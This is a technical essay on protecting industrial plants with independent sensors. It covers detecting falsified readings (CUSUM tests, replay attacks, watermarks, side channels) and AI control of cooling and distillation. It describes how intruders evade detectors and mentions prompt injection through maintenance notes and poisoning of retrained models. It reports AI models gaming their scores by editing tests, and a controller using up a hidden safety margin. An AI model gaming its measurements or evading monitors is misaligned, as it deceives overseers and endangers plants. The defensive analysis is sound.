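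The case for CIE therefore rests more on the individual devices than on the method. Relief valves, overspeed trips and synchronism checks have long records against ordinary faults, and their mechanism doesn't depend on why the pressure or speed is too high. An owner can test each one directly, for example by giving the controller a false temperature and checking that the thermostat still opens the contactor. It is still unproven that a CIE team finds the right places for such devices more often than a competent safety engineer would with an ordinary HAZOP. In the hydrogen study, an ordinary HAZOP might well have found the link between the two plants' controls too. Most of the published support also comes from the laboratory that created the method and from organisations funded by the same department.

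### Cost, upkeep, efficiency and skills

The usual answer to objections about cost is that security is cheap if engineers consider it early. Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* (2022) compares it to rustproofing, which works better in the factory than afterwards. This argument is convincing for the hydrogen plant, but most plants already exist. For those, Lampe and colleagues describe retrofits that depend on the budget and how much risk the owner accepts. They also warn that the analysis can take substantial effort, and advise keeping descriptions brief and focusing on the critical steps. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (2025) promises lower life-cycle costs.

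The device is often a small part of the expense. Suppose a hardwired trip costs $20,000 to install, lasts 20 years and needs $2,000 of testing a year, for a total of $3,000 a year. If it guards against a $10 million loss, it pays for itself by preventing one such loss in about 3,300 years. If it also shuts the plant down falsely once every ten years, at $50,000 each time, the annual cost rises to $8,000 and it has to prevent one loss in 1,250 years. Using three switches and requiring two to agree would nearly end the false trips, but at $9,000 a year it would cost slightly more than a single switch with its false trips.

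The objection that Texas City and Buncefield support best is that a plant that neglects its existing instruments will also neglect the new ones. Proponents can reply that digital equipment needs upkeep too, and Wright and Lampe list patches, version records, exported logs and stored copies of working configurations. A pressure switch needs none of these, but someone does have to test it by applying pressure. The workbook's questions about engineered controls include how the owner will confirm that the controls still work after the plant expands, and whether staff have found ways around them.

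Systems lose some efficiency when engineers remove digital functions. Wright and Sachs acknowledge that digital technology makes systems faster, more capable and cheaper to run. Without the demand link, the hydrogen plant can no longer draw more steam automatically when hydrogen prices rise, and someone at the reactor has to agree to each change. Proponents reply that CIE restricts only the functions that could cause the worst consequences, and that Idaho National Laboratory intends it to supplement ordinary security. The microgrid's owner kept the network for convenience and accepted the risk of losing the microgrid.

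The last objection is that few people understand both the process and the attacker. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that training engineers in cybersecurity, or computer specialists in engineering, is expensive and often ineffective. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* says engineers need not become cyber experts, because they contribute their own tools and decisions. They still need to work with a cybersecurity specialist for a week, which a large utility can arrange but a town water system with two employees cannot. More than 22 universities now teach the subject in engineering courses or certificate programmes, according to the laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering* web page, which also offers free analysis tools for microgrids, batteries and gas compressor stations. A small utility may benefit more from a consultant who has already done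 the analysis for a similar plant, since pumps and tanks differ much less from town to town than the networks that control them.

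## Test-bed experiments with sensors read outside the controller

Nobody at Texas City worked out the flow balance, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. It predicts the level in a vessel from the flows in and out, compares the prediction with the level sensor's reading, and raises an alarm if they disagree. Researchers have tried such software, and monitors with their own sensors, on small working plants built for experiments. The best known is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) in Singapore, a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages.

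### Comparing readings with a physical model

For a water tank, the prediction takes one line of arithmetic:

predicted level = last level + (inflow − outflow) / base area.

If the sensor reports a smaller rise than this, then the sensor or a flow meter is wrong, or the tank is leaking.

The difference between the reading y(k) at sample k and the predicted value ŷ(k) is the residual:

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k).

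The simplest test raises an alarm whenever one residual passes a limit. A tight limit causes alarms from ordinary noise, while a loose one misses a small error that persists for hours. A cumulative test, known as CUSUM, adds up small errors instead:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − δ), with an alarm when S(k) > τ.

S starts at zero. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the usual residual, so S keeps falling back to zero on a normal day. Suppose δ = 0.15, the alarm threshold τ = 1, and a fault or an intruder makes every residual 0.35 in size. Each sample then adds 0.20 to S, which first exceeds τ on the sixth sample and triggers the alarm. A single-sample test with a limit of 0.5 would never raise an alarm. Doubling τ to 2 would reduce false alarms but delay this alarm to the eleventh sample.

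An intruder who knows these settings can stay just within them. A first error of 1.15 brings S to exactly 1, and an error of 0.15 in each later sample keeps it there. The tank model starts each prediction from the last reading it received, so the errors accumulate, and after 100 samples the reading can be wrong by 16. Under the single-sample test, it could be wrong by 50.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) judges detectors by the damage an undetected intruder could still do at a given rate of false alarms, because such an intruder keeps the detection rate at zero, making it useless as a measure.

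They tried this on SWaT by placing their own device on the network between the sensors and the controller. With limits set for a false-alarm probability of 0.01, both tests detected a crude attack in which a falsely high pH reading kept the acid pump running. When the pump did not stop on command but its status signal showed that it had, only the cumulative test raised an alarm.

The stealthy attacks were harder to stop. One SWaT tank overflows at 1.1 metres, and its controller closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8, so a false reading has to be 0.3 metres below the true level to cause a spill. The experimenters ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. The single-sample test prevented a spill only at limits that caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented one with a false alarm every 170 minutes, or about eight a day.

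The acid stage was less well protected because its chemistry is harder to model. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes. The intruder could push the pH below that level in under three minutes against a linear model, and in a little over five against the most detailed nonlinear model. Urbina and colleagues concluded that no model they tried could prevent this indefinitely.

All these detectors read the same network messages as the controllers, so they fail the tests of independence. The papers describing them acknowledge that, as a result, an intruder who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residual at zero while driving the plant into any unsafe state.

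### Why a replay passes

An attacker who replays recorded readings keeps the residual small without any calculation and, according to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020), without detailed knowledge of the plant. Yesterday's readings are physically consistent, so when the controller receives them again today, it issues roughly the same commands, and the model uses those commands to predict roughly the same readings. The residuals look like those of a normal day, and S stays near zero. According to the literature review in *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*, Mo and Sinopoli showed that replays can defeat residual tests and proposed a countermeasure.

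At Natanz, Stuxnet replayed recorded sensor data in a short loop. Real sensor noise never repeats exactly, so software that searches for identical stretches of data can find a loop. A residual test does not check for this repetition. An intruder can avoid detection by the search software by adding fresh noise to the recording.

More advanced software does no better. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors, from classical statistics to neural networks, on data from a real sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels and from a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Blakely altered stretches of the recorded data to imitate nine kinds of attack and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, or about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

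The best classical detectors flagged essentially every altered sample in seven of the nine attacks on the real plant. For replayed readings, the best result in every family of detectors was 0.00 on both the plant and the simulator.

Real replays may be slightly easier to catch than this suggests. Blakely wrote the old readings into data from a plant that was running normally, so there was no damage for the other sensors to detect. A saboteur replays readings to hide something, and any affected instrument left out of the replay may reveal it.

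### A second reading, or a random nudge

An independent sensor can expose a replay because the replayed data does not change its reading. The same cumulative test works if r is the difference between the display and the independent gauge. Suppose the display replays a steady 5 bar while the true pressure climbs by 0.1 bar per reading. A dial gauge and a display with the accuracies assumed earlier can differ by 0.35 bar when nothing is wrong, so the allowance might be 0.4 bar. S stays at zero for four readings, then rises to 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5. With τ = 1, the alarm triggers at the ninth reading, when the true pressure is 5.9 bar.

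Mo and Sinopoli's countermeasure needs no new sensor. Software adds a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to the commands. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes the watermark as random noise that excites the system, after which the defender checks whether the response fits the system's dynamics. A recording of old readings does not match the new signal because it contains the response to an earlier one.

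Suppose the software nudges a pump's speed up or down at random every second, and each nudge moves the pressure by 0.1 bar in the same direction a second later. Noise in the reading has a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, so no single nudge is visible. The software multiplies each pressure change by +1 if the nudge was upwards and −1 if it was downwards, then averages the results. Live readings average about 0.1 bar and replayed ones about 0. After 400 seconds the random error in the average is only about 0.01 bar, so a threshold of 0.05 bar separates the two with less than one chance in 100,000 of a mistake either way. With nudges half as large, the test takes four times as long for the same accuracy.

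*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) treats the size of the watermark signal as a trade-off between detecting attacks and controlling the process well. Constant small movements may also wear out valves. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) tests the idea on WADI, a physical test bed for water distribution, instead of in simulation.

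Unlike a separate gauge, a watermark works only if it stays secret. An intruder who can read the commands and has learned how the process responds can calculate false readings that match each change the watermark makes. The monitor that checks for the watermark also depends on the ordinary sensors and network, so it isn't out-of-band, and a plant should not run it on the controller it is checking.

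### Monitors with their own sensors

The experiment closest to Bochman's idea of separate vibration sensors at Natanz took place in Iran. Parvinnia, Safari and Keshavarz Haddad, of two universities in Shiraz, fitted extra sensors to a three-stage centrifugal propane compressor and trained a neural network on its normal behaviour. According to the magazine Communications of the ACM, they attacked the system and reported detecting the anomalies with high precision, early enough to shut the machine down. The arrangement is out-of-band only if the computer running the neural network has no connection to the control system.

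Specialists who spoke to the magazine were sceptical. Dmitri Gazizulin, an engineer at the bearing manufacturer SKF, said that a pressure and a valve position can each be within normal limits but together harm the machine. Sujeet Shenoi, a professor at the University of Tulsa, said that rotating machines all differ slightly and wear over time, so each would need its own continually updated model. He thought this was infeasible for the centrifuges at Natanz.

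These objections apply more to the neural network than to the sensors. A separate speed pickup with a fixed limit needs no training, and engineers set the limit from the rotor's strength, which varies little between machines of the same design.

Tapping the existing wiring costs less than adding sensors. A technician puts a 250-ohm resistor in a transmitter's 4 to 20 mA loop, and a separate recorder measures the voltage across it, which runs from 1 to 5 volts. Like the current meter in the earlier 8-bar pipe example, the tap exposes changes in the controller but not a change to the transmitter's range. The resistor also uses up to 5 volts of the loop's supply, and if it breaks, the controller loses its signal.

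The evidence for taps is indirect. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) describes replays of signals at Purdue University's small research reactor, the only reactor in the United States with fully digital controls. The experimenters assume that an intruder can reach the control layer but not the sensors below it, which are what a tap would read. In a related study, *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), the detection software receives the same data as the operators, so any falsification upstream affects both.

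The same problem appears in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic* (2026), which uses SWaT data to build four attack scenarios with 20 examples of each. In two scenarios, the operator-level records look harmless while the records closer to the controllers keep the attack's values. A detector that sees only the operator-level records would find no sign of these attacks. Reading the controllers' traffic helps, but only if the controllers report accurate values.

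Small manufacturing differences give each sensor its own pattern of noise. *NoiSense* used these patterns to recognise 44 sensors of six types, with up to 97 per cent accuracy, in water treatment and distribution systems. The method can reveal that somebody has swapped a sensor or is sending invented values.

An error rate of 3 per cent is high for continuous use, since one check a minute would produce about 43 false alarms a day for each sensor. Requiring three failures in a row would cut this to about one a month if the errors were independent, which they may not be. The noise is also part of the ordinary readings, so a replay of them contains the genuine sensor's noise. *NoiSense* therefore proposes a challenge-response protocol, which, like a watermark, requires a response that no old recording contains.

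A controller's processor gives off weak **electromagnetic emissions** that vary with the program it is running. *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (2017) reports measurements on a Siemens S7-317, from the same product series as the S7-315 that ran the rotor drives at Natanz. The method could detect even minor malicious changes to the program without any knowledge of the chip's instructions. *Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!* (2017) describes ZEUS, a system that uses an inexpensive sensor placed near the controller without touching it. ZEUS also intercepts new programs on the plant's network as engineers load them, and that part is not out-of-band.

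*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) applies the same approach to chips. It treats power use and emissions as out-of-band sensors that can show whether a device is running authorised firmware, even when its debugging port is closed.

Such a monitor would probably have detected Stuxnet's code on a monitored controller, since the code suspended or bypassed the plant's program. It might well miss a changed range setting, because the controller runs the same instructions with a different value. It does not measure conditions in the pipe, so it cannot replace a gauge.

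**Message timing** can also identify a controller, because a PLC repeats its program in a cycle whose length varies slightly from one device to another. *Scanning the Cycle* (Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues, 2021) estimated these cycles from network traffic for six Allen-Bradley controllers at SWaT, and for four Wago controllers and four Siemens devices at EPIC, an electric power test bed. The paper reports high accuracy and a number of false alarms that it considers manageable for an operator. The researchers also added a watermark to the timing to detect advanced replay attacks.

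| Monitor | Where its data come from | Out-of-band? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model at SWaT | Control network | No | Replays and slow false readings |
| Extra sensors on a compressor | The machine itself | Yes, if its computer is isolated | Harmful combinations of normal values |
| Tap on the sensor wiring | Current in the loop | Yes, from the transmitter onwards | A transmitter with a false range |
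| Sensor noise | Ordinary readings | No | A recording of the same sensor |
| Controller emissions | Air beside the controller | Yes, but only for the program | False data fed to an unchanged program |
| Message timing | Control network | No | A genuine controller with false settings |

A more convenient design puts the detector inside the PLC. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) reports high accuracy across six attack scenarios on a scale model of an oil terminal. The detector can also block floods of network traffic, which a dial gauge cannot do. But an intruder who takes over the PLC may be able to switch the detector off.

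### Analog sensors can be misled too

A sensor that bypasses the controller still has wires and usually an amplifier, and these can pick up interference. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) reports that attackers can falsify sensor outputs from a distance with electromagnetic and other signals. It grades a system's security by what an attacker can achieve, from disturbing a reading to dictating its exact course. An out-of-band gauge may prevent an attacker from dictating its reading and still be open to disturbance. Disturbance does less harm because an erratic needle makes people suspicious.

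*Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* (2022) explains that analog signals are easier to disturb than digital ones because many sensing elements produce only a few millivolts, while digital signals run at volts. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an experiment in which Tu and colleagues shifted the readings of several kinds of temperature sensor without setting off any alarm for abnormal temperatures. A thermocouple connected to a separate recorder by a long cable could have this weakness even if no software is involved. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) calls the threat emerging and critical.

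*NoiSense* reports that noise patterns unexpectedly also exposed analog spoofing of sensors that send out a signal and measure its return, because the spoofing changes the energy the sensor receives. The 2026 paper proposes a detector for image sensors, which matters to plants that watch their dial gauges by camera.

Shielded cable, an amplifier close to the sensing element and a locked enclosure also make interference harder. Two sensors that work on different principles are better still, because a signal that shifts an electronic thermometer does not move the pointer of a mechanical one. But anyone who can reach a mechanical gauge can close its isolating valve or damage its mechanism, so it needs a seal and regular comparison with another instrument.

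A residual test is also useful here. If an attacker falsifies one tank's level reading, it will no longer agree with the mass balance calculated from the flow meters. Software on the network and an independent sensor on the pipe can therefore each catch some attacks that the other misses, provided the intruder does not control both.

### From the test bed to a working plant

Blakely's experiment most clearly measures how much performance can fall on real data. The table shows the share of altered samples that the best detector in a family caught. The attack design and false-alarm rate were the same for both sets of data.

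| Attack | Detector family | Simulator | Real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small setpoint changes, as if by an operator | Classical statistics | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | Classical statistics | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | Neural networks | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Coupled readings moved together | Models of dependency | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Replay | Any | 0.00 | 0.00 |

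One process was real and the other simulated, but they also differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot show that simulation caused the gap. The detectors' ranking carried over somewhat better than their detection rates, but about 22 per cent of pairs still changed places. One type of detector, which uses the rate of change, gave a stuck sensor a lower suspicion score than a healthy one because a stuck reading varies unusually little, so it would have missed the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

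*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that reviews repeatedly report dataset-dependent results and doubts about realism. Normal behaviour shifts even within SWaT, where *DAICS* (2020) found that some devices, such as a standby pump, behaved differently in the training and test data. Such shifts cause more false alarms.

The tank at SWaT had one false alarm every 170 minutes, so a utility with 100 such tanks would have about 850 a day. Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic from a working US water utility with more than 100 controllers. They could not attack the utility, but they compared detectors on its data. Predicting a signal from others that move with it, instead of from its own past alone, left an intruder who had falsified only that signal less room to change it undetected. However, their graphs for these signals only cover detectors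 that raise a false alarm at least once every 17 minutes or so, which no control room would accept.

Test data also leave out startups and shutdowns, when plants are most dangerous. In the sodium loop's record, 96.4 per cent of the segments covered steady running and none covered a startup or shutdown. The tower at Texas City overflowed during a startup. A model trained on steady running would probably have raised so many alarms that morning that staff would have ignored them.

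Directly comparing a display with an independent gauge should carry over better, although none of these experiments tested this. The allowed difference between the two readings depends on the accuracy of the instruments, not on how the plant behaves, so it is the same during startup as during steady operation, once operators account for any delay between the readings. The comparison also needs no training data, which an intruder could contaminate. Its false alarms come from dirt, drift and closed valves, which maintenance staff need to find anyway.

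## AI control of working plants, and the 2025 guidance on checking it

The detectors on the test beds only raised alarms. At some working plants, software trained on data now chooses the settings, and its only information about the state of the plant comes from the plant's ordinary sensors. Published accounts of two deployments show what such software reads, what it can change and what limits it. One controlled cooling in Google's data centres, and the other controls a distillation column in Japan.

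### Google's cooling systems, 2016 to 2022

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Pumps, fans, cooling towers and large refrigeration machines called chillers remove that heat. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced software that recommended settings for this equipment, and reported a 40 per cent cut in the energy used for cooling. At that stage, data centre managers chose whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

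Google announced in August 2018 that the software now set the equipment directly. Operators had prompted the change because carrying out its recommendations by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the software sent readings from thousands of sensors to remote computers every five minutes. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, predicted how possible settings would affect energy use. The software then chose the settings with the lowest predicted use that met its safety limits.

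Google built eight safety mechanisms around the software, two of which screened its commands. The software discarded settings whose effects it could not predict confidently and checked the rest against limits written by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checked them again before acting. Most of the other mechanisms monitored the software or took control away from it smoothly. Operators could take over at any time, and conventional rules were available as a backup. Cooling was 12 per cent more efficient than before at launch and about 30 per cent more efficient nine months later. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the possible savings.

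Checking a command twice does not protect against a bad measurement. If a thermometer reads 3 degrees low, and both the remote software and the local control system use it, both will approve settings that leave the water 3 degrees too warm. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the local system had its own sensors.

The answer is clearer for two later trials that Luo, Paduraru and colleagues ran in commercial buildings with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the best score, which here meant using less energy. The AI read 50 of the 176 available measurements and chose 12 settings every five minutes, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps running.

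Fifty-nine limits applied to the settings themselves. At one site, for example, the AI could ask a chiller only for water between 40 and 52°F (4 and 11°C). The software could guarantee that it obeyed these. Another 24 limits applied to measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, and for these it had to predict what would happen over the next 15 minutes. Ten neural networks made the prediction, and the software allowed a combination of settings only if

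average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit,

where the spread is their standard deviation. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.6, a spread of 0.3 passes and a spread of 0.5 fails. The AI therefore kept further from the limit when it was unsure. A drifting sensor would not necessarily have made it unsure, because all ten networks learned from that sensor and could agree on the same wrong value.

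Each trial lasted three months, with the AI and Trane's rule-based control running the plant on alternate days. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at a university campus and 13 per cent less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to it.

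The limits on measurements relied on the same sensors as the AI. Luo and colleagues found sensors that had drifted, stuck, jumped or given physically impossible readings, and some whose units did not match those of the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but staff noticed others only by watching the AI closely. If the AI broke a limit by too much, or found no permitted settings, the building returned to rule-based control until an operator switched the AI back on. This protects against a faulty AI but does little about a faulty thermometer, because its wrong readings can make a broken limit look normal and can also cause errors in the rule-based control.

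A useful side effect of alternating days was that the fallback ran every second day, so a fault in it could not have stayed hidden for long. In permanent use, a fallback might not run for months.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at similar temperatures. Conventional automatic control could not run the column well, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They tried to keep the liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat, and as little steam, as possible. In 2020 the owner, JSR, and the control-system maker Yokogawa began training a reinforcement learning program to adjust the valves. JSR's rubber business has since become ENEOS Materials.

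The program learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers checked its choices against past and live data, and for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in those they accepted. The program then ran the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, through rain and snow. Yokogawa (2022) reports that all the product met its standards. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned him during the test to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

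The owner formally adopted the system in March 2023. According to Yokogawa (2023), it had by then run for nearly a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and had used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports more than four years of routine use without problems caused by the model. All these figures come from the two companies.

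Fixed rules limit what the AI may do, and the plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown. Operators can stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

The companies do not say which sensors each barrier uses. The AI's limits and the ordinary alarms probably use the same control-system level transmitter as the AI, while the emergency shutdown may have separate instruments. If the transmitter at Yokkaichi read 20 percentage points low, the AI would hold the true level 20 points too high, and a high-level alarm on the same signal would not sound until the true level was 20 points above the alarm's setting. Only a separate switch or gauge would reveal the error.

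Good control also makes a stuck sensor harder to notice. The AI keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the staff would like 2 per cent. The reading used to wander all day but now hardly moves, so a frozen reading looks normal, as the rotor speed reading did at Natanz. Operators could check the sensor by moving the target a few per cent once a day and watching whether the reading follows, along with the sight glass if the column has one.

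### What is in use in 2026

Yokogawa has since used several cooperating copies of the same algorithm at a plant with more dangerous contents, Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Cook (2025) reports that the plant uses 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less power. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the system relies on the existing plant's safety functions, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when the system was announced.

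Honeywell, another large maker of control systems, aims to automate the whole control room. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a platform that makes recommendations and some automated decisions, with a live proof of concept at the Ruwais site of Borouge, a petrochemical producer in Abu Dhabi. Early pilots suggest that it can predict trouble 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, according to Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward "autonomous control rooms" with Borouge Pilot* (2026). Honeywell planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026. The announcement mentions AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, but does not specify whether they use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

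Suppliers that do describe language models use them for office and engineering work. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026) describes engineers talking to simulation and refinery-planning programs, with a user directing each task. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes a product, launched in September 2026, whose agents find production problems and help staff resolve them. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* argues that such agents coordinate and recommend more than they control, and that few companies use them in production.

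CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from government agencies in seven countries, makes a similar distinction. It places language models mainly on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and other kinds of machine learning closer to the sensors and controllers.

In 2026, reinforcement learning directly controls a few process units, but none of these announcements describes a language model that moves a valve on its own. An operator can still move a valve by accepting a recommendation without checking it.

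### A wrong summary or an invented value

A language model that writes a shift report can misstate a reading or make one up. The transmitter, controller and ordinary display are still correct, so anyone who compares the report with the display will find the error. An independent gauge is needed only if the report has replaced the display.

Few people will compare every figure. Suppose a report quotes 200 readings and the model gets one in 1,000 wrong. The chance of at least one error in a report is

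1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18,

or nearly one report in five. If a supervisor checks ten of the 200 figures at random, a single error escapes 95 times in 100. Checking the same dozen critical readings every time is more useful, and staff can take those from local gauges.

Software without a language model can also fill in missing measurements. The cooling system in the commercial buildings could fill a short gap in its readings with an earlier reading. This is reasonable for a temperature that changes slowly, but a display or report should mark the value as old.

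### Falsified input from an intruder

An AI that receives a replayed pressure reading of 5 bar will act on it, just as a conventional controller does. With an AI in control, though, people may no longer be handling the valves. An operator who has turned a valve by hand every 15 minutes may notice that the column is not responding as usual. Software might also detect this, but the best detectors in Blakely's experiment caught no replays.

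AI also gives an intruder new ways in. A language model that reads maintenance notes can follow text in a note as if it were an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection, so an intruder who can write to the notes may be able to steer the model. Software that keeps learning can also learn from false data. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day on all the data collected so far. With this method, a week of falsified readings would make up nearly a quarter of a month's training data and would keep affecting decisions after the intruder had left.

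Running the AI remotely adds a network connection. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This works for software that only advises, but software that controls the plant from outside, as Google's did, must also be able to send commands back in.

### An AI that improves the indicator instead of the plant

A reinforcement learning program learns to improve a score calculated from measurements. If the program finds an action that improves the measurements without improving the plant, nothing in the training discourages that action.

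Suppose two chillers can do the same job, one drawing 520 kilowatts and the other 500, and the meter on the first reads 10 per cent low. The AI receives readings of 468 and 500 kilowatts, so it picks the first chiller. It records a saving of 32 kilowatts while the building uses 20 more. The electricity company's meter, which is not used to score the AI, would show the increase.

Evidence of such behaviour outside industry grew during 2025 and 2026, as AI developers and outside testers reported language models that raised their scores without doing the task. Some models, told to repair a program until it passed its tests, edited the tests or wrote code that worked only on those tests. Most of these reports concern programming, where a model often has access to the files used to score it. A plant controller usually cannot rewrite its sensors, but it can affect what they measure, for instance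 by sending most of the cooling to the area around a vessel's only thermometer.

The published accounts of the Google, Trane and Yokkaichi systems report no such case, but this does not rule one out. The accounts come mainly from the companies that built or sold the systems, and they describe no independent instruments that would have revealed one.

The closest example is a miscalibrated thermometer in the commercial buildings. Each chiller had its own thermometer, and another in the common pipe showed whether the water met its limit of 45°F. One chiller's thermometer read 2 degrees higher than the one in the pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45, the pipe read 43. The AI worked out that it could set the chiller to 47 and still meet the limit, which saved energy. Luo and colleagues present this as a correction, and it was one if the chiller's thermometer was wrong. The AI would have done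 the same if the thermometer in the pipe had been wrong instead.

| Which thermometer is wrong | Chiller reads | Pipe reads | True temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chiller's, 2 degrees high | 47°F | 45°F | 45°F |
| The pipe's, 2 degrees low | 47°F | 45°F | 47°F |

In the second case the old setting of 45 had kept the water exactly at its limit, and the AI's new setting took it 2 degrees over. The error had wasted a little energy but had also acted as a safety margin, which the AI used up. In an office building this makes the water slightly warmer. Where a limit protects a pressure vessel, it could be serious, and an engineer would want a third thermometer before accepting the saving.

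That third thermometer is a useful check only while its reading is kept out of the score used to train the AI. If engineers add the reading to the score, the AI will learn to get good readings from that thermometer too, and the plant will need another one to check the AI.

| Source of the false picture | Can the ordinary display reveal it? | Can an independent gauge reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summary or invented value | Yes, if the display does not depend on the AI | Yes |
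| Falsified input | No, if the display receives the same false data | Yes |
| Indicator improved instead of the plant | Usually not | Yes, if it measures what matters and is not part of the score |

### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

CISA published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with partners including the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies first ask owners to consider whether they need AI at all. NSA (2025) summarizes this as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

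The guidance recommends that owners train staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. Because language models can invent plausible data, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Owners should be able to return any process to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds in advance for doing so. They should also limit active control by AI when no person takes part in its decisions.

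The guidance is explicitly voluntary. It does not specify which measurements need an alternative sensor, how independent that sensor must be, how often somebody should read it, or how large a disagreement should count, although these details decide whether a check works. A voltage reading that reaches the operator through the same PLC as the AI's data fits the wording but fails the tests of independence given earlier, as does a temperature sensor that the AI already uses.

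Two suggestions in the 2025 guidance could weaken independence. The first is to build AI monitoring tools into existing operator displays where possible. This is convenient for operators, but an intruder who controls those displays could then also hide the AI's behaviour. The second is that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed limits towards anomaly detection as an owner gains experience. Anomaly detectors can miss a replay attack, so owners have good reason to keep fixed limits on independent sensors as well.

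Keeping a person in the loop is hard. Software that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At one minute each, careful review would take 4.8 hours, and an operator who has approved hundreds of good decisions will probably stop reading them. Google's operators asked for direct AI control partly for this reason. At Yokkaichi, people reviewed the recommendations for six months, then let the AI act alone within fixed limits. The guidance asks owners to limit such control but does not ban it, so the Yokkaichi arrangement may well be compatible with it.

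### Losing the skill to run the plant by hand

Falling back to manual control works only if someone still knows how to operate the plant by hand. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They give no measurements of how fast this happens.

At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the Yokkaichi operators would have made about 35,000 a year themselves. After four years of AI control, they have missed roughly 140,000 chances to practise, and anyone hired since 2022 may never have run the column by hand. Operators would need that skill immediately if the AI failed on a cold, wet night.

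Suppliers present the lower demand for experience as an advantage. Honeywell (2026) says its platform can help ease the shortage of skilled workers as long-time operators retire. It expects less experienced operators to run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, and each operator to take on more responsibilities. This helps plants that cannot find experienced staff, but it also means that fewer people, with less practice, will be present when the AI stops. Staff can learn from the software, though. The team at Yokkaichi says it gained new know-how by watching valve movements that no human would have tried, and Google's operators said the recommendations had taught them better ways to spread the cooling load.

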